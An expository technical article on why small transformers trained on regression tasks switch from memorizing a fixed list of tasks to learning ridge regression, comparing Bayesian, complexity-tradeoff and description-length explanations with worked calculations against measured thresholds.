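# Why task-diversity thresholds fall where they do: Bayesian and complexity-tradeoff explanations

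## What is a task-diversity threshold, and why does it need explaining?

A task-diversity threshold is the number of distinct training tasks above which a neural network learns a general method that also solves new tasks, instead of memorizing the ones it was trained on. Researchers have studied such thresholds mostly in small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on artificial problems. They use artificial problems because they can compute exactly what a perfect memorizer and a perfect generalist would answer, then check which of them the network resembles.

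In-context learning is the ability to use examples in the input to solve a task without changing the network's weights. For example, a language model given "hot, cold; wet, dry; early" will probably continue with "late". It picks up the task from the two pairs, without being retrained to produce opposites. This example doesn't show whether a network can do the same with a task unlike anything in its training data, or whether it only recognizes tasks it has already stored. That question is hard to answer using language because nobody can list or count the tasks in a web-sized collection of text.

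### Regression from a fixed list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression instead of language because its tasks are easy to count. Each task is a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers. To build a training sequence, the experimenter picks one task and uses it to generate $k$ examples. Each example pairs a random input $x$ (also $d$ numbers) with a target $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$. The network is not given $w$, so it has to predict each $y$ from the current $x$ and the earlier pairs. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error, averaged over all positions. The standard set-up has $d = 8$, $k = 16$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.25.

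Earlier experiments drew a new $w$ for every sequence, and networks trained that way learn ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed list of $M$ vectors from a standard normal distribution before training, where $M$ is the task diversity. Each training sequence used a vector chosen uniformly at random from that list.

The inputs and the noise are still new each time, so the network almost never sees the same sequence twice, but it can memorize the list of tasks. It has many chances to do so, because half a million training steps with 256 sequences each make 128 million sequences, or 125,000 per task when $M = 1{,}024$. To check whether the network has learned more than the list, the experimenter draws new vectors from the same normal distribution and tests it on those.

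### The two ideal predictors

Under squared error, the best guess for the next $y$ is its average value given everything seen so far. Any other guess adds its squared distance from that average to the expected error. The average depends on the Bayesian prior, the starting assumption about which tasks are possible and how probable each one is. Two priors are natural here.

The memorizing predictor has a prior that covers only the $M$ training tasks, with probability $1/M$ each. After $s$ examples, its estimate of the hidden vector is

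$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-E_1/2\sigma^2} + \dots + e^{-E_M/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_{j \le s} (w_i^\top x_j - y_j)^2.$$

$E_i$ is the total squared error that training vector $w_i$ makes on the examples so far. The estimate is an average of the training vectors, each weighted by its likelihood, meaning how probable the observed targets would be if that vector were the hidden one. Before any examples arrive, the estimate is the plain average of the training vectors. As examples accumulate, the vector that fits them best gets nearly all the weight. Raventós and colleagues call this predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error.

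The generalizing predictor has as its prior the whole normal distribution that the tasks came from. The average then works out to ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I_d)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far, $y$ is the column of their targets and $I_d$ is the identity matrix. It is ordinary least squares with a pull towards zero, and the pull is stronger when the noise is larger. The training list appears nowhere in the formula.

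Both predictors use the examples, so both learn in context in the broad sense. The memorizing predictor uses them only to identify which of $M$ known tasks they come from. In papers that describe in-context learning as "emerging" at the threshold, the term refers to the ability to handle new tasks.

The same pair of predictors exists outside regression. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) also trained networks on draws of coloured balls from $M$ urns, each with its own mix of colours. The memorizing predictor compares the draws with the $M$ training urns. The generalizing predictor doesn't use the training urns; it counts the colours drawn so far and adds a small constant to each count.

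### A case small enough to do by hand

Take one dimension and two training tasks, $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The predictor sees a single example at $x = 1$. For simplicity, suppose the noise in that example happens to be zero, so $y$ equals the hidden $w$.

Suppose the hidden task is new, with $w = 0.5$, so $y = 0.5$. The memorizing predictor has two candidates. The task $w = 1$ misses the target by 0.5 and gets an unnormalized weight of $\exp(-0.5^2/0.5) \approx 0.607$, while $w = -1$ misses by 1.5 and gets $\exp(-1.5^2/0.5) \approx 0.011$. The example is therefore about 55 times as probable under the first task as under the second (the likelihood ratio). The two tasks were equally likely before the example, so the odds after it, the posterior odds, are also about 55 to 1. The weighted average of the two tasks is 0.964, nearly double the true value. Ridge regression reduces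 here to $xy/(x^2 + \sigma^2) = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4$.

| Hidden task | Memorizing estimate | Generalizing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the training list) | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 (new) | 0.964 | 0.4 |
| 2 (new) | 1.000 | 1.6 |

On the training task, the memorizing predictor is almost exactly right, while ridge regression guesses too low because it shrinks its estimate toward zero. Ridge regression is more accurate on both new tasks. The memorizing predictor only averages its two stored tasks, so it can't return anything outside the range from −1 to 1, and more examples make it worse. After ten noise-free examples at $x = 1$ from the task $w = 0.5$, ridge regression's estimate is 0.488, while the memorizing predictor's is 1 to many decimal places.

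### Why the threshold is a puzzle

The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks. Ridge regression's expected loss is higher by exactly the mean squared difference between the two predictors' answers. This excess is the memorizing predictor's fit advantage, $\Delta L(M)$. It shrinks as the list of tasks grows, because a long enough list of random vectors approximates the distribution they came from, and the two predictors coincide in the limit of infinite $M$. But Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that at every finite $M$ a network can still lower its training loss by specializing in the tasks on the list.

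Apart from any explicit penalty on large weights, training only lowers that loss. So one would expect a model with enough capacity and enough training steps to memorize at every $M$.

The trained network behaves like the memorizing predictor only when $M$, the number of training tasks, is small. Raventós and colleagues found that beyond a threshold, between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks in their standard set-up, the network's predictions match those of ridge regression and its training loss stays above what memorizing would achieve. They also tested tasks along a path between two training vectors. In the middle of the path, a network trained on 32 tasks did about as badly as the memorizing predictor, while one trained on $2^{15}$ tasks did as well as ridge regression.

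Experiments by Raventós and colleagues count against two simple explanations of the threshold. The first is that the memorizing predictor and ridge regression give nearly the same predictions by that point, so a network that memorized would look like one that generalized. However, at the threshold the memorizing predictor is still clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, and the network isn't. The second is that the network memorizes the list of tasks imprecisely because it lacks room to store thousands of vectors exactly. To test this, they built a memorizing predictor that replaces each stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the cloud's width to give the best results on new tasks. The network still outperformed it.

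Some networks learn the general solution first and then lose it, a pattern called transience. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed this in a classification problem. Each input held eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth image to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from the context. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights. To find out which it was doing, they tested it on sequences with the labels randomly reassigned, where only copying from context works.

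Accuracy on that test rose and then decayed, while the training loss kept falling. The network was slowly switching from copying labels in the context to recalling stored ones, though copying had been enough to solve every training sequence. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decay because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Training on more classes of character slowed the decay but did not prevent it. Their setting is related to the regression one but differs in that a network that recalls stored labels can ignore the context altogether, while dMMSE always uses it.

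In regression, the evidence comes from Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, who trained networks in nearly the same set-up as Raventós and colleagues, with $M$ from 2 to $2^{20}$. For $M$ between $2^7$ and $2^{11}$, the loss on new tasks fell until it equalled the loss on training tasks and agreed with ridge regression. It then rose again, and the network ended training between the two predictors. Networks trained on fewer tasks never fully generalized, while those trained on more tasks generalized and continued to do so. Panwar and colleagues call the reversal "forgetting", and Carroll and colleagues, who reproduced it, call it "transient ridge". This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data first and finds the general rule much later.

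Transience makes the puzzle harder because neither low loss nor simplicity explains it alone. If networks simply end up at the lowest loss they can reach, the final memorization is no surprise, but it's unclear why they first pass through a worse-fitting solution. Singh and colleagues close by asking why in-context learning emerges at all if longer training removes it. A bias toward simple solutions, which Panwar and colleagues suggest, would account for the earlier solution but not for the later switch to memorization. Wurgaft and colleagues also ask why a network with no room to memorize would learn the solution that matches the process that generated the tasks, when there are endless other ways to fit the data imperfectly.

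### The argument over the word "Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues call the general solution "non-Bayesian" in their title although, as they note, ridge regression is the Bayesian answer under a normal prior. They mean that it is non-Bayesian relative to a particular prior, the distribution of training tasks. An earlier theory had explained in-context learning as Bayesian inference over those tasks, in which the network infers from the examples which training task produced them and predicts accordingly. When the training distribution is a list of $M$ vectors, the Bayesian predictor under that prior is dMMSE, and a network that behaves like ridge regression departs from it. Panwar and colleagues use the same standard, although in their conclusion they call the departure "apparent".

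Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is "under what assumptions is it Bayesian". Nobody disputes one part of their answer, that the generalizing predictor is optimal for the distribution the tasks came from. But the network was trained on only $M$ tasks drawn from that distribution, and this optimality doesn't explain how it came to act on a prior that also covers the tasks it wasn't trained on.

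The other part of their answer has more to it. They apply Bayesian reasoning a second time, one level up, with the two predictors themselves as the rival hypotheses and the training data as the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{mem} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{gen} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{mem})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{gen})} \times \frac{P(\text{mem})}{P(\text{gen})}.$$

This is the sum from the two-task example with new occupants. Say that a preference for simple solutions puts the prior odds at 1 to 1,000 against the memorizing predictor, which has a long list to carry around, and that the training data are 50 times as probable under it as under the generalizing one. The posterior odds are then 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20. The generalizing predictor stays well ahead despite its worse fit, and a learner that sides with it is following Bayes' rule to the letter. Had the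 data been 50,000 times as probable under the memorizing predictor, the odds would be 50 to 1 the other way. (These numbers are invented.)

At the level of a single sequence, the disagreement is mostly about words. Both sides agree on what the networks do and on which prior makes each predictor optimal. The claim about the second level is substantive but risky, because almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior if the prior can be chosen afterwards. The claim explains the behaviour only to the extent that the preference for simplicity is derived independently of it. Wurgaft and colleagues partly meet this condition. They estimate each predictor's complexity from the size of its compressed code and data, without using the network, but they fit the strength of the complexity penalty and two other numbers to the network's own predictions. They conclude only that in-context learning is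 approximately Bayesian, given a bias towards simple solutions and a learner that extracts less from each further sequence.

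## Where do measured thresholds fall, and what moves them?

The best-known thresholds come from Raventós and colleagues, who located them by checking how extra training data changes a network. They trained two sizes of transformer on the standard regression problem, using 128 million training sequences in the basic run. The larger has 8 layers and represents each position in the sequence with 128 numbers (its width), and the smaller has 4 layers and a width of 64.

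After training, they measured how far the network's predictions on new tasks were from those of ridge regression:

$$\Delta_{\text{ridge}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{kd}\sum_{s=1}^{k}\left(f_s - \hat y_s^{\,\text{ridge}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $f_s$ is the network's prediction for the $s$-th target and $\hat y_s^{\,\text{ridge}}$ is ridge regression's. Dividing by $d$ makes the distances comparable across task dimensions.

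Raising the batch size from 256 sequences to 512, and then to 1,024, moved the networks further from ridge regression when there were $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ tasks, and closer to it when there were more. The curves of distance against $M$, one for each batch size, therefore cross at the threshold given earlier, between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). For the 4-layer network, they cross between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks (2,048 and 4,096).

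Several checks suggest that this crossing doesn't depend on details of the set-up. Doubling the number of steps gave the same crossing point as doubling the batch size. Networks trained on the same total number of sequences, in batches of 128, 256 or 512, behaved identically at every $M$. The threshold also stayed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ when the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. Ridge regression isn't optimal for those tasks, so the comparison was with a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks.

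The change also appears in the weights. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks that shared their initial weights, inputs and noise and differed only in their tasks. They then averaged the weights of a network trained on $M$ tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks. If the two networks had learned very different solutions, the average should work badly. Its training loss was far above that of the two originals for $M$ below $2^{13}$, but hardly higher from about $2^{13}$ upwards. This is one doubling above the small network's crossing point, which is reasonable agreement for such a different measurement.

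### Three definitions of the threshold

The crossing point depends on the direction extra data moves a network, not on the network's current position. A network can be moving away from ridge regression while still giving answers similar to those of ridge regression.

Wurgaft and colleagues measure position instead. Write $D(a, b)$ for the distance between the predictions of $a$ and $b$, which in regression is their mean squared difference. The relative distance of a network $f$ is

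$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{D(f, \text{gen}) - D(f, \text{mem})}{D(\text{gen}, \text{mem})}\right).$$

A network identical to the generalizing predictor scores 0 and one identical to the memorizing predictor scores 1. The threshold is the $M$ at which the score is 0.5, where the network is equally far from both predictors.

With squared distances, this formula locates the point nearest to the network on the straight line from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one. The score is how far along the line that point is. Error at right angles to the line does not affect the score, so a network can score 0.5 without resembling either predictor. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, for example early in training when a regression network outputs a constant. Wurgaft and colleagues set such values to 0 or 1.

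The third definition is based on which predictor the finished network resembles, so the threshold depends on how close the resemblance must be. In the larger networks of Raventós and colleagues, the loss on training tasks follows the memorizing predictor's up to about $2^6$ tasks and then rises above it. With $2^{10}$ tasks, the network beats the memorizing predictor on tasks midway between two stored ones but is still worse than ridge regression. With $2^{15}$, it matches ridge regression. The transition therefore spans a factor of about 500 in the number of tasks, and the network would reach a relative distance of 0.5 somewhere in that range.

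The definitions can even disagree about which way a network is moving. Suppose the squared distance between the two predictors is 1. Early in training, a network is 0.50 from the generalizing predictor and 1.30 from the memorizing one, which gives a relative distance of 0.1. Later it is 0.10 and 0.70 away, which gives 0.2. The network has moved closer to ridge regression, so by the crossing-point definition it's above the threshold. But its relative distance has moved toward memorization. (These numbers are invented.)

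Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern in regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks. Over 100,000 steps the networks approached both predictors, but they approached the memorizing one faster. The absolute distance includes general errors that shrink as any network trains, while the relative distance leaves them out. The relative distance is therefore better for judging which predictor the network matches more closely, and the absolute distance is better for judging how well the network handles new tasks. The relative distance becomes less reliable at large $M$, where the two predictors nearly agree and the formula divides by a very small number.

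A threshold defined by position also depends on the amount of training, because transience makes the $M$ at which the relative distance equals 0.5 rise as training goes on. This makes thresholds from different papers hard to compare. Wurgaft and colleagues treat 256 regression tasks as already past the threshold, while the larger network of Raventós and colleagues crosses above $2^{14}$. The first figure comes from 12.8 million training sequences and the second from at least 128 million. The networks, context lengths and noise levels also differ, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the definition.

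### Does the threshold exist outside the predictions?

All three definitions usually rely on comparing predictions, but different beliefs about the hidden task can lead to the same prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two-dimensional tasks. After one observation, a normal prior and a prior that favours vectors containing zeros both lead to an average estimate of (0.5, 0.5), so both predict an average target of 0 for the input $(1, -1)$. However, the likely targets cluster around 0 under the normal prior, while under the other prior they form two groups on either side of 0.

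Aswadi and colleagues avoid this problem with predictive Monte Carlo, which recovers the network's implied distribution over $w$. Their network outputs a probability distribution for each target. They give it a few examples, then repeatedly add a random input and a target drawn from the network's distribution for that input. After many repetitions, they fit ordinary least squares to the completed sequence, which gives one vector $w$. Many such runs give a sample of vectors that approximates the network's posterior distribution over tasks. If they start from an empty sequence, they get its prior.

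In regression with $d = 8$, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing predictor's posterior toward the generalizing predictor's as $M$ grew. It also showed transience at $M = 32$. In the urn problem, at the sequence length tested, the threshold appeared in the posterior but not in the predictions.

This replication is useful because it doesn't use distances between average predictions, but it is stronger evidence that a threshold exists than of where it falls. The method is valid only if the order of examples stops mattering in the long sequences that the network generates, and Aswadi and colleagues could not verify this. When they gave examples from a new task to a network trained on 8 tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither predictor, and they don't know whether the network or the method caused the mismatch.

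### Dimension, capacity and weight decay

Raventós and colleagues trained a third, larger network, with 12 layers and a width of 256, to find the effect of task dimension $d$. Its threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled: it was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks at $d = 8$, $2^{15}$ at $d = 16$ and $2^{16}$ at $d = 32$.

This growth is much slower than one would expect if the network had to see training tasks close to every possible task. The number of vectors needed to cover a sphere to a fixed precision grows exponentially with dimension. As a rough illustration, if $2^{14}$ vectors were enough in 8 dimensions, 16 dimensions would need about $2^{28}$ and 32 dimensions about $2^{56}$. This problem does affect the memorizing predictor. With $M$ fixed at $2^{20}$, it moved further from ridge regression as the dimension rose, while the trained network's distance from ridge regression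 barely changed.

The linear trend rests on three points, though, each accurate only to about a factor of two. Raventós and colleagues also set the context length to $2d$ and raised the noise with $d$ to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of $d$.

Capacity raises the threshold, but only up to a point. Making the 4-layer network wider or deeper raised its threshold, while widening the 8-layer network had no visible effect. A standard layer of this type has about 12 times the square of its width in weights, which gives about 1.6 million weights in the 8-layer network's layers and 0.2 million in the 4-layer network's. The weight counts and the thresholds both differ by a factor of about eight, but if the threshold were proportional to the number of weights, widening the 8-layer network should have raised its threshold too.

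Other studies found effects in the same direction. Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorization in the urn problem when they widened the feed-forward layers, and Carroll and colleagues saw slightly lower thresholds in smaller regression networks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) shows the levelling off most clearly, in a different kind of problem. As the width rose from 32 to 512, the threshold rose from $2^{5.0}$ tasks to $2^{6.4}$, $2^{7.2}$, $2^{8.3}$ and finally $2^{8.6}$. The first increase in width multiplied the threshold by about 2.6, and the last by only 1.2.

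Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, has the opposite effect. When Raventós and colleagues increased its strength over three orders of magnitude, the threshold of the 8-layer network fell consistently. But more weight decay also left the networks above the threshold further from ridge regression, so a lower threshold doesn't mean a better general solution. Raventós and colleagues suggest that implicit regularization, built into training itself, may cause the transition when there is no weight decay. The experiment is consistent with that but doesn't identify the regularization.

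### Could the network be memorizing imprecisely?

If capacity matters, perhaps a network above the threshold is a memorizing predictor with a blurry memory. Raventós and colleagues tested this with the smoothed predictor mentioned earlier. If $\epsilon$ is the width of the Gaussian cloud around each training vector, its estimate is

$$\hat w_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \beta_i \left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I_d}{\epsilon^2}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2} + \frac{w_i}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

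where $\beta_i$ is the probability, given the examples, that the hidden task came from cloud $i$. Each term in the sum is a ridge regression that shrinks its estimate toward $w_i$ instead of toward zero. When $\epsilon$ is close to 0, the result is the ordinary memorizing predictor. When $\epsilon$ is very large, the prior is far wider than the true distribution of tasks and the estimate hardly shrinks at all. The best width is somewhere in between, and they found it by simulation for each $M$.

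With $2^{13}$ or more tasks, the network had a lower error on new tasks than the smoothed predictor at its best width. So even slightly below the 8-layer network's threshold, the network is not just a memorizing predictor that stores every task with the same amount of random imprecision.

It doesn't rule out every kind of imperfect memory. The training vectors already have a variance of about 1 in each direction, like the true distribution, and the clouds add $\epsilon^2$ to that, so the smoothed prior is always a little too wide. A version that also pulled the stored vectors inwards would be harder to rule out. A network could also store some tasks well and others not at all, as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports for Markov chains once there are more than about $2^8$ chains.

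### Is the number of tasks what matters?

When the training budget is fixed, having more tasks also means fewer sequences per task. In the basic run of Raventós and colleagues, each task generates about 2 million sequences when $M = 64$ but only about 7,800 when $M = 2^{14}$. So the threshold might really be a minimum amount of data per task.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, a group of rare tasks together made up a tenth of the training data. Adding more tasks to the group shrank each one's share, and the network eventually switched from retrieving stored tasks to extrapolating. When each rare task kept its share as more were added, the network continued retrieving at every number of tasks tested, up to $2^8$. The paper concludes that the shrinking data per task causes the transition.

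Data per task can't be the whole explanation in regression. Raventós and colleagues trained their 4-layer network on eight times the usual data, and the crossing point stayed where it was. With that much data, each of $2^{12}$ tasks has as many sequences as each of $2^9$ tasks in the basic run. If only data per task mattered, the crossing point should have moved to eight times as many tasks. The two results don't contradict each other, because $2^8$ tasks is far below the regression thresholds, and we would expect a network with enough data to memorize there anyway.

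The statistics of the list matter as well as its length. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on lists of exactly 256 tasks, with $d = 8$, $k = 16$ and a noise variance of 0.25. They adjusted every list to have zero mean and equal variance in all directions. The lists differed mainly in their kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that measures how far the tails depart from those of a normal distribution. (A random sample from a normal distribution usually has some of this departure by chance.)

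All the networks first approached ridge regression. The one trained on an ordinary random list then began to memorize. A network whose list had 30% of the usual excess kurtosis started memorizing later, and one whose list had none kept generalizing throughout the run. Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is "how Gaussian the training tasks are, not how many there are". The experiment shows that $M$ alone can't predict the outcome. But the lists with reduced kurtosis were also symmetric, unlike the ordinary one, so the cleanest comparison is between the two symmetric lists. In natural samples, $M$ is also linked to how Gaussian the list is, because a longer list is usually closer to Gaussian.

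They also reproduced the effect of task diversity without a transformer. They used a random-features network, whose hidden features stay fixed while training adjusts only how the network combines them. On new tasks, the network followed the memorizing predictor up to $M = 4$, then approached ridge regression until about $M = 64$ but never quite matched it. This kind of change therefore doesn't require attention or learned features, although they may affect where it happens.

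Diversity can also mean how widely the tasks are spread. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) draws training vectors from a cap on a sphere and test vectors from the opposite side. Networks began to succeed on the opposite side once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre. That angle was the same at every task dimension tested, unlike the threshold in $M$. Extending a theory of one threshold to the other would require further argument.

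### Facts to test the theories against

The table lists the measurements that an explanation of the threshold in $M$ has to match and, for each one, a result that would count against the explanation.

| Property | Measurement | A theory is in trouble if it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Above some $M$, networks match ridge regression although memorizing would give a lower training loss | memorization at every $M$ within ordinary training runs |
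| Location | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ tasks for the 8-layer network and $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ for the 4-layer one | a value that depends on $M$ and the data but not on the network |
| Movement with training | The crossing point stays in place with more data, while the $M$ at which relative distance is 0.5 rises | the same behaviour for both definitions |
| Dimension | The threshold roughly doubles when $d$ and $k$ double at a constant signal-to-noise ratio | exponential growth with $d$ |
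| Capacity | Width and depth raise the threshold in small networks, and the effect of width levels off | no effect, or growth in proportion to the number of weights at every size |
| Regularization | Stronger weight decay lowers the threshold | no effect, or a higher threshold |

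## How can the cost of memorizing tasks set a threshold?

The explanations that treat memorizing and generalizing as competitors share one inequality. It comes from taking the logarithm of the posterior odds introduced earlier.

The likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per training sequence, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per sequence. Suppose the memorizing predictor's loss is lower by $\Delta L(M)$ bits per sequence on average. Each bit of advantage doubles the probability of the observed targets, so 3 bits make them eight times as probable. Over $N$ training sequences, the evidence for memorizing adds up to $N\,\Delta L(M)$ bits.

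For the prior odds, assume that every extra bit of complexity halves a predictor's probability. If the memorizing predictor is $\Delta K(M)$ bits more complex, it starts that many bits behind:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{mem} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{gen} \mid \text{data})} = N\,\Delta L(M) - \Delta K(M).$$

Memorizing wins when $N\,\Delta L(M) > \Delta K(M)$.

As $M$ increases with $N$ fixed, the complexity gap grows, because every new task is another vector to store, while the fit advantage shrinks. Memorizing is favored when $M$ is small but not when $M$ is large, so the gap and the advantage are equal at some value of $M$ in between. That value is a task-diversity threshold.

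If $M$ stays fixed and $N$ grows instead, the left side rises in proportion to $N$ while the right side doesn't move. They meet at

$$N^* = \frac{\Delta K(M)}{\Delta L(M)}.$$

The generalizing predictor is favored before $N^*$ and the memorizing predictor is favored afterwards, a switch known as transience. On this account, the threshold and transience are the same boundary, which a network can cross by training on fewer tasks or for longer.

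The derivation is not specific to neural networks. It assumes that the learner gives all the evidence its full weight and that the prior halves with each additional bit, and either assumption could fail for a real network.

### The same inequality as a description length

The inequality also has a reading without probabilities of predictors. Suppose a sender has to transmit all the training targets to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can first transmit a predictor and then encode the targets with it. An outcome to which the predictor gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a predictor that fits well makes the second part short. The total is

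$$\text{bits to state the predictor} + \text{bits to encode the targets with it}.$$

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) uses this two-part code to connect simplicity with generalization. A long program that fits the data closely can need more bits in total than a short one that fits less well. With $N$ sequences, the memorizing predictor needs fewer bits in total exactly when the bits it saves on the targets, $N\,\Delta L(M)$, exceed the extra bits needed to describe it, $\Delta K(M)$.

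For the generalizing predictor, the first part is the formula for ridge regression and perhaps a few numbers. For the memorizing predictor, it is another short formula plus the list of $M$ vectors. Because the vectors are random, no program can compress them much, so $\Delta K(M)$ is close to $cM$, where $c$ is the number of bits per stored task.

This also suggests why a network that doesn't memorize would learn ridge regression. Among predictors that don't use the list, ridge regression has the lowest expected loss when the tasks come from a normal distribution. Another short program would make the first part of the code only slightly shorter, while its higher loss would make the second part longer with each additional sequence.

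An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute it for every object, and it depends on the programming language, but switching between general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. Changing the language therefore can't remove complexity that keeps growing with $M$. A transformer isn't a general-purpose language, though, so this bound doesn't determine how much of its capacity a stored task uses.

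### Where an ideal learner would switch

The inequality can be checked against the standard set-up of Raventós and colleagues, with $d = 8$, $k = 16$, a noise variance of 0.25 and $1.28 \times 10^8$ training sequences. (The calculation that follows is this text's own.)

Start with the fit advantage. Both predictors need the same number of bits for the noise in the targets, so those bits cancel. Beyond the noise, the generalizing predictor has to learn the task vector from nothing, and this costs as many bits as the sequence carries about the vector:

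$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \det\left(I_d + \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}\right)\right] \approx 22.2 \text{ bits}.$$

Roughly speaking, 16 examples reduce the standard deviation of our uncertainty about each of the eight numbers from 1 to about 0.15, which amounts to 2.8 bits of information per number.

The memorizing predictor only has to find out which of $M$ stored tasks it is facing, and that takes $\log_2 M$ bits. So

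$$\Delta L(M) \approx 22.2 - \log_2 M.$$

Doubling the list reduces the advantage by one bit. The formula slightly underestimates the advantage when $M$ is very large, because 16 examples then no longer identify the task with certainty, so they provide fewer than $\log_2 M$ bits.

At 8 bits per number, storing a task takes 64 bits. Rounding the numbers to 8 bits raises the memorizing predictor's loss by only about 0.03 bits per sequence. The table gives $N^*$, the number of sequences after which memorizing becomes the better strategy, for this storage size and a much larger one.

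| Tasks ($M$) | Fit advantage, bits per sequence | $N^*$ at 64 bits per task | $N^*$ at 1,000 bits per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ | 12.2 | 5,400 | 84,000 |
| $2^{14}$ | 8.2 | 128,000 | 2.0 million |
| $2^{18}$ | 4.2 | 4.0 million | 62 million |
| $2^{21}$ | 1.2 | 112 million | 1.7 billion |

At 64 bits per task and with 128 million sequences, the two sides of the inequality meet at about 2.2 million tasks, so an ideal learner would still memorize $2^{21}$ tasks. Correcting the formula for uncertain identification would at most roughly double this threshold. The measured threshold is between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, so the calculated value is too high by a factor of roughly 70 to 130. With $2^{14}$ tasks, the ideal learner would have switched to memorizing after about 500 of the 500,000 training steps.

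The estimate of 64 bits per task may be too low, since a network probably can't store a vector as efficiently as a computer file can. At 1,000 bits per task, the two sides are equal at about 440,000 tasks, or $2^{18.75}$, which is still 13 to 27 times the measured value. Using about 16 times as many bits per task lowers the threshold only fivefold, because the fit advantage is larger when there are fewer tasks.

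The threshold would fall where Raventós and colleagues found it only if each task accounted for between 28,000 and 64,000 bits. That is implausibly many if the bits are literal storage. In a run with $M = 2^{14}$, all the examples from one task determine its eight numbers to only about 76 bits of precision in total, so any further bits would store noise. The whole list of tasks would take up about a billion bits, while the 1.6 million weights in the 8-layer network's layers take up only about 50 million at 32 bits each.

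With 125 bits per number at every dimension, and with context length and noise scaled as in the experiments, the calculated threshold is 440,000 tasks at $d = 8$, 1.5 million at $d = 16$ and 2.2 million at $d = 32$. The calculated threshold therefore rises fivefold, while Raventós and colleagues measured a fourfold rise, so the calculation gets the growth with dimension about right but not the threshold values themselves. It also doesn't account for the network, so it can't explain the eightfold difference between the thresholds of the 4-layer and 8-layer networks unless the number of bits needed to memorize a task differs between them.

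The calculated threshold also rises with more data. At 1,000 bits per task, eight times as many sequences would raise it from 440,000 tasks to 1.6 million. The threshold defined by relative distance rises too, but the crossing point doesn't.

The simple argument therefore predicts a threshold, but in the wrong place. Using squared error, which the networks actually minimize, is unlikely to correct this. When squared error is scored as a code length with a fixed noise variance of 0.25, it tends to increase the fit advantage and raise the calculated threshold. Either a network extracts much less evidence from each sequence than an ideal learner would, or the length of a list of tasks is the wrong measure of complexity inside a network. Wurgaft and colleagues correct for both, while singular learning theory replaces program length with the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity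 derived from the network's weights.

### Does next-token training supply the penalty?

The argument depends on a complexity penalty, but the training loss has no explicit one. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that next-token prediction, in which a network predicts each item of a sequence from the earlier ones, already favours simple models.

Their argument uses a different way of compressing data, called prequential coding. The sender and the receiver agree on a learning algorithm $T$. The sender encodes the first item, both sides fit a model to it, and the sender uses that model to encode the second item. Both then refit the model to two items, and so on. The sender never has to transmit the fitted model, because the receiver can fit the same one. The total length is

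$$L_{\text{preq}}(D; T) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} -\log_2 p_{T(D_{1:i})}(d_{i+1}),$$

where $D_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ of $n$ items. Simple models need few examples to pin down, so an algorithm that fits simple models soon predicts well and gives a short code. The sum is also exactly the next-token loss of a network that reads the items in order, if the network's weights are taken to define $T$ and its internal activations to hold the fitted model. Lowering that loss therefore favours algorithms that fit simple models with low error.

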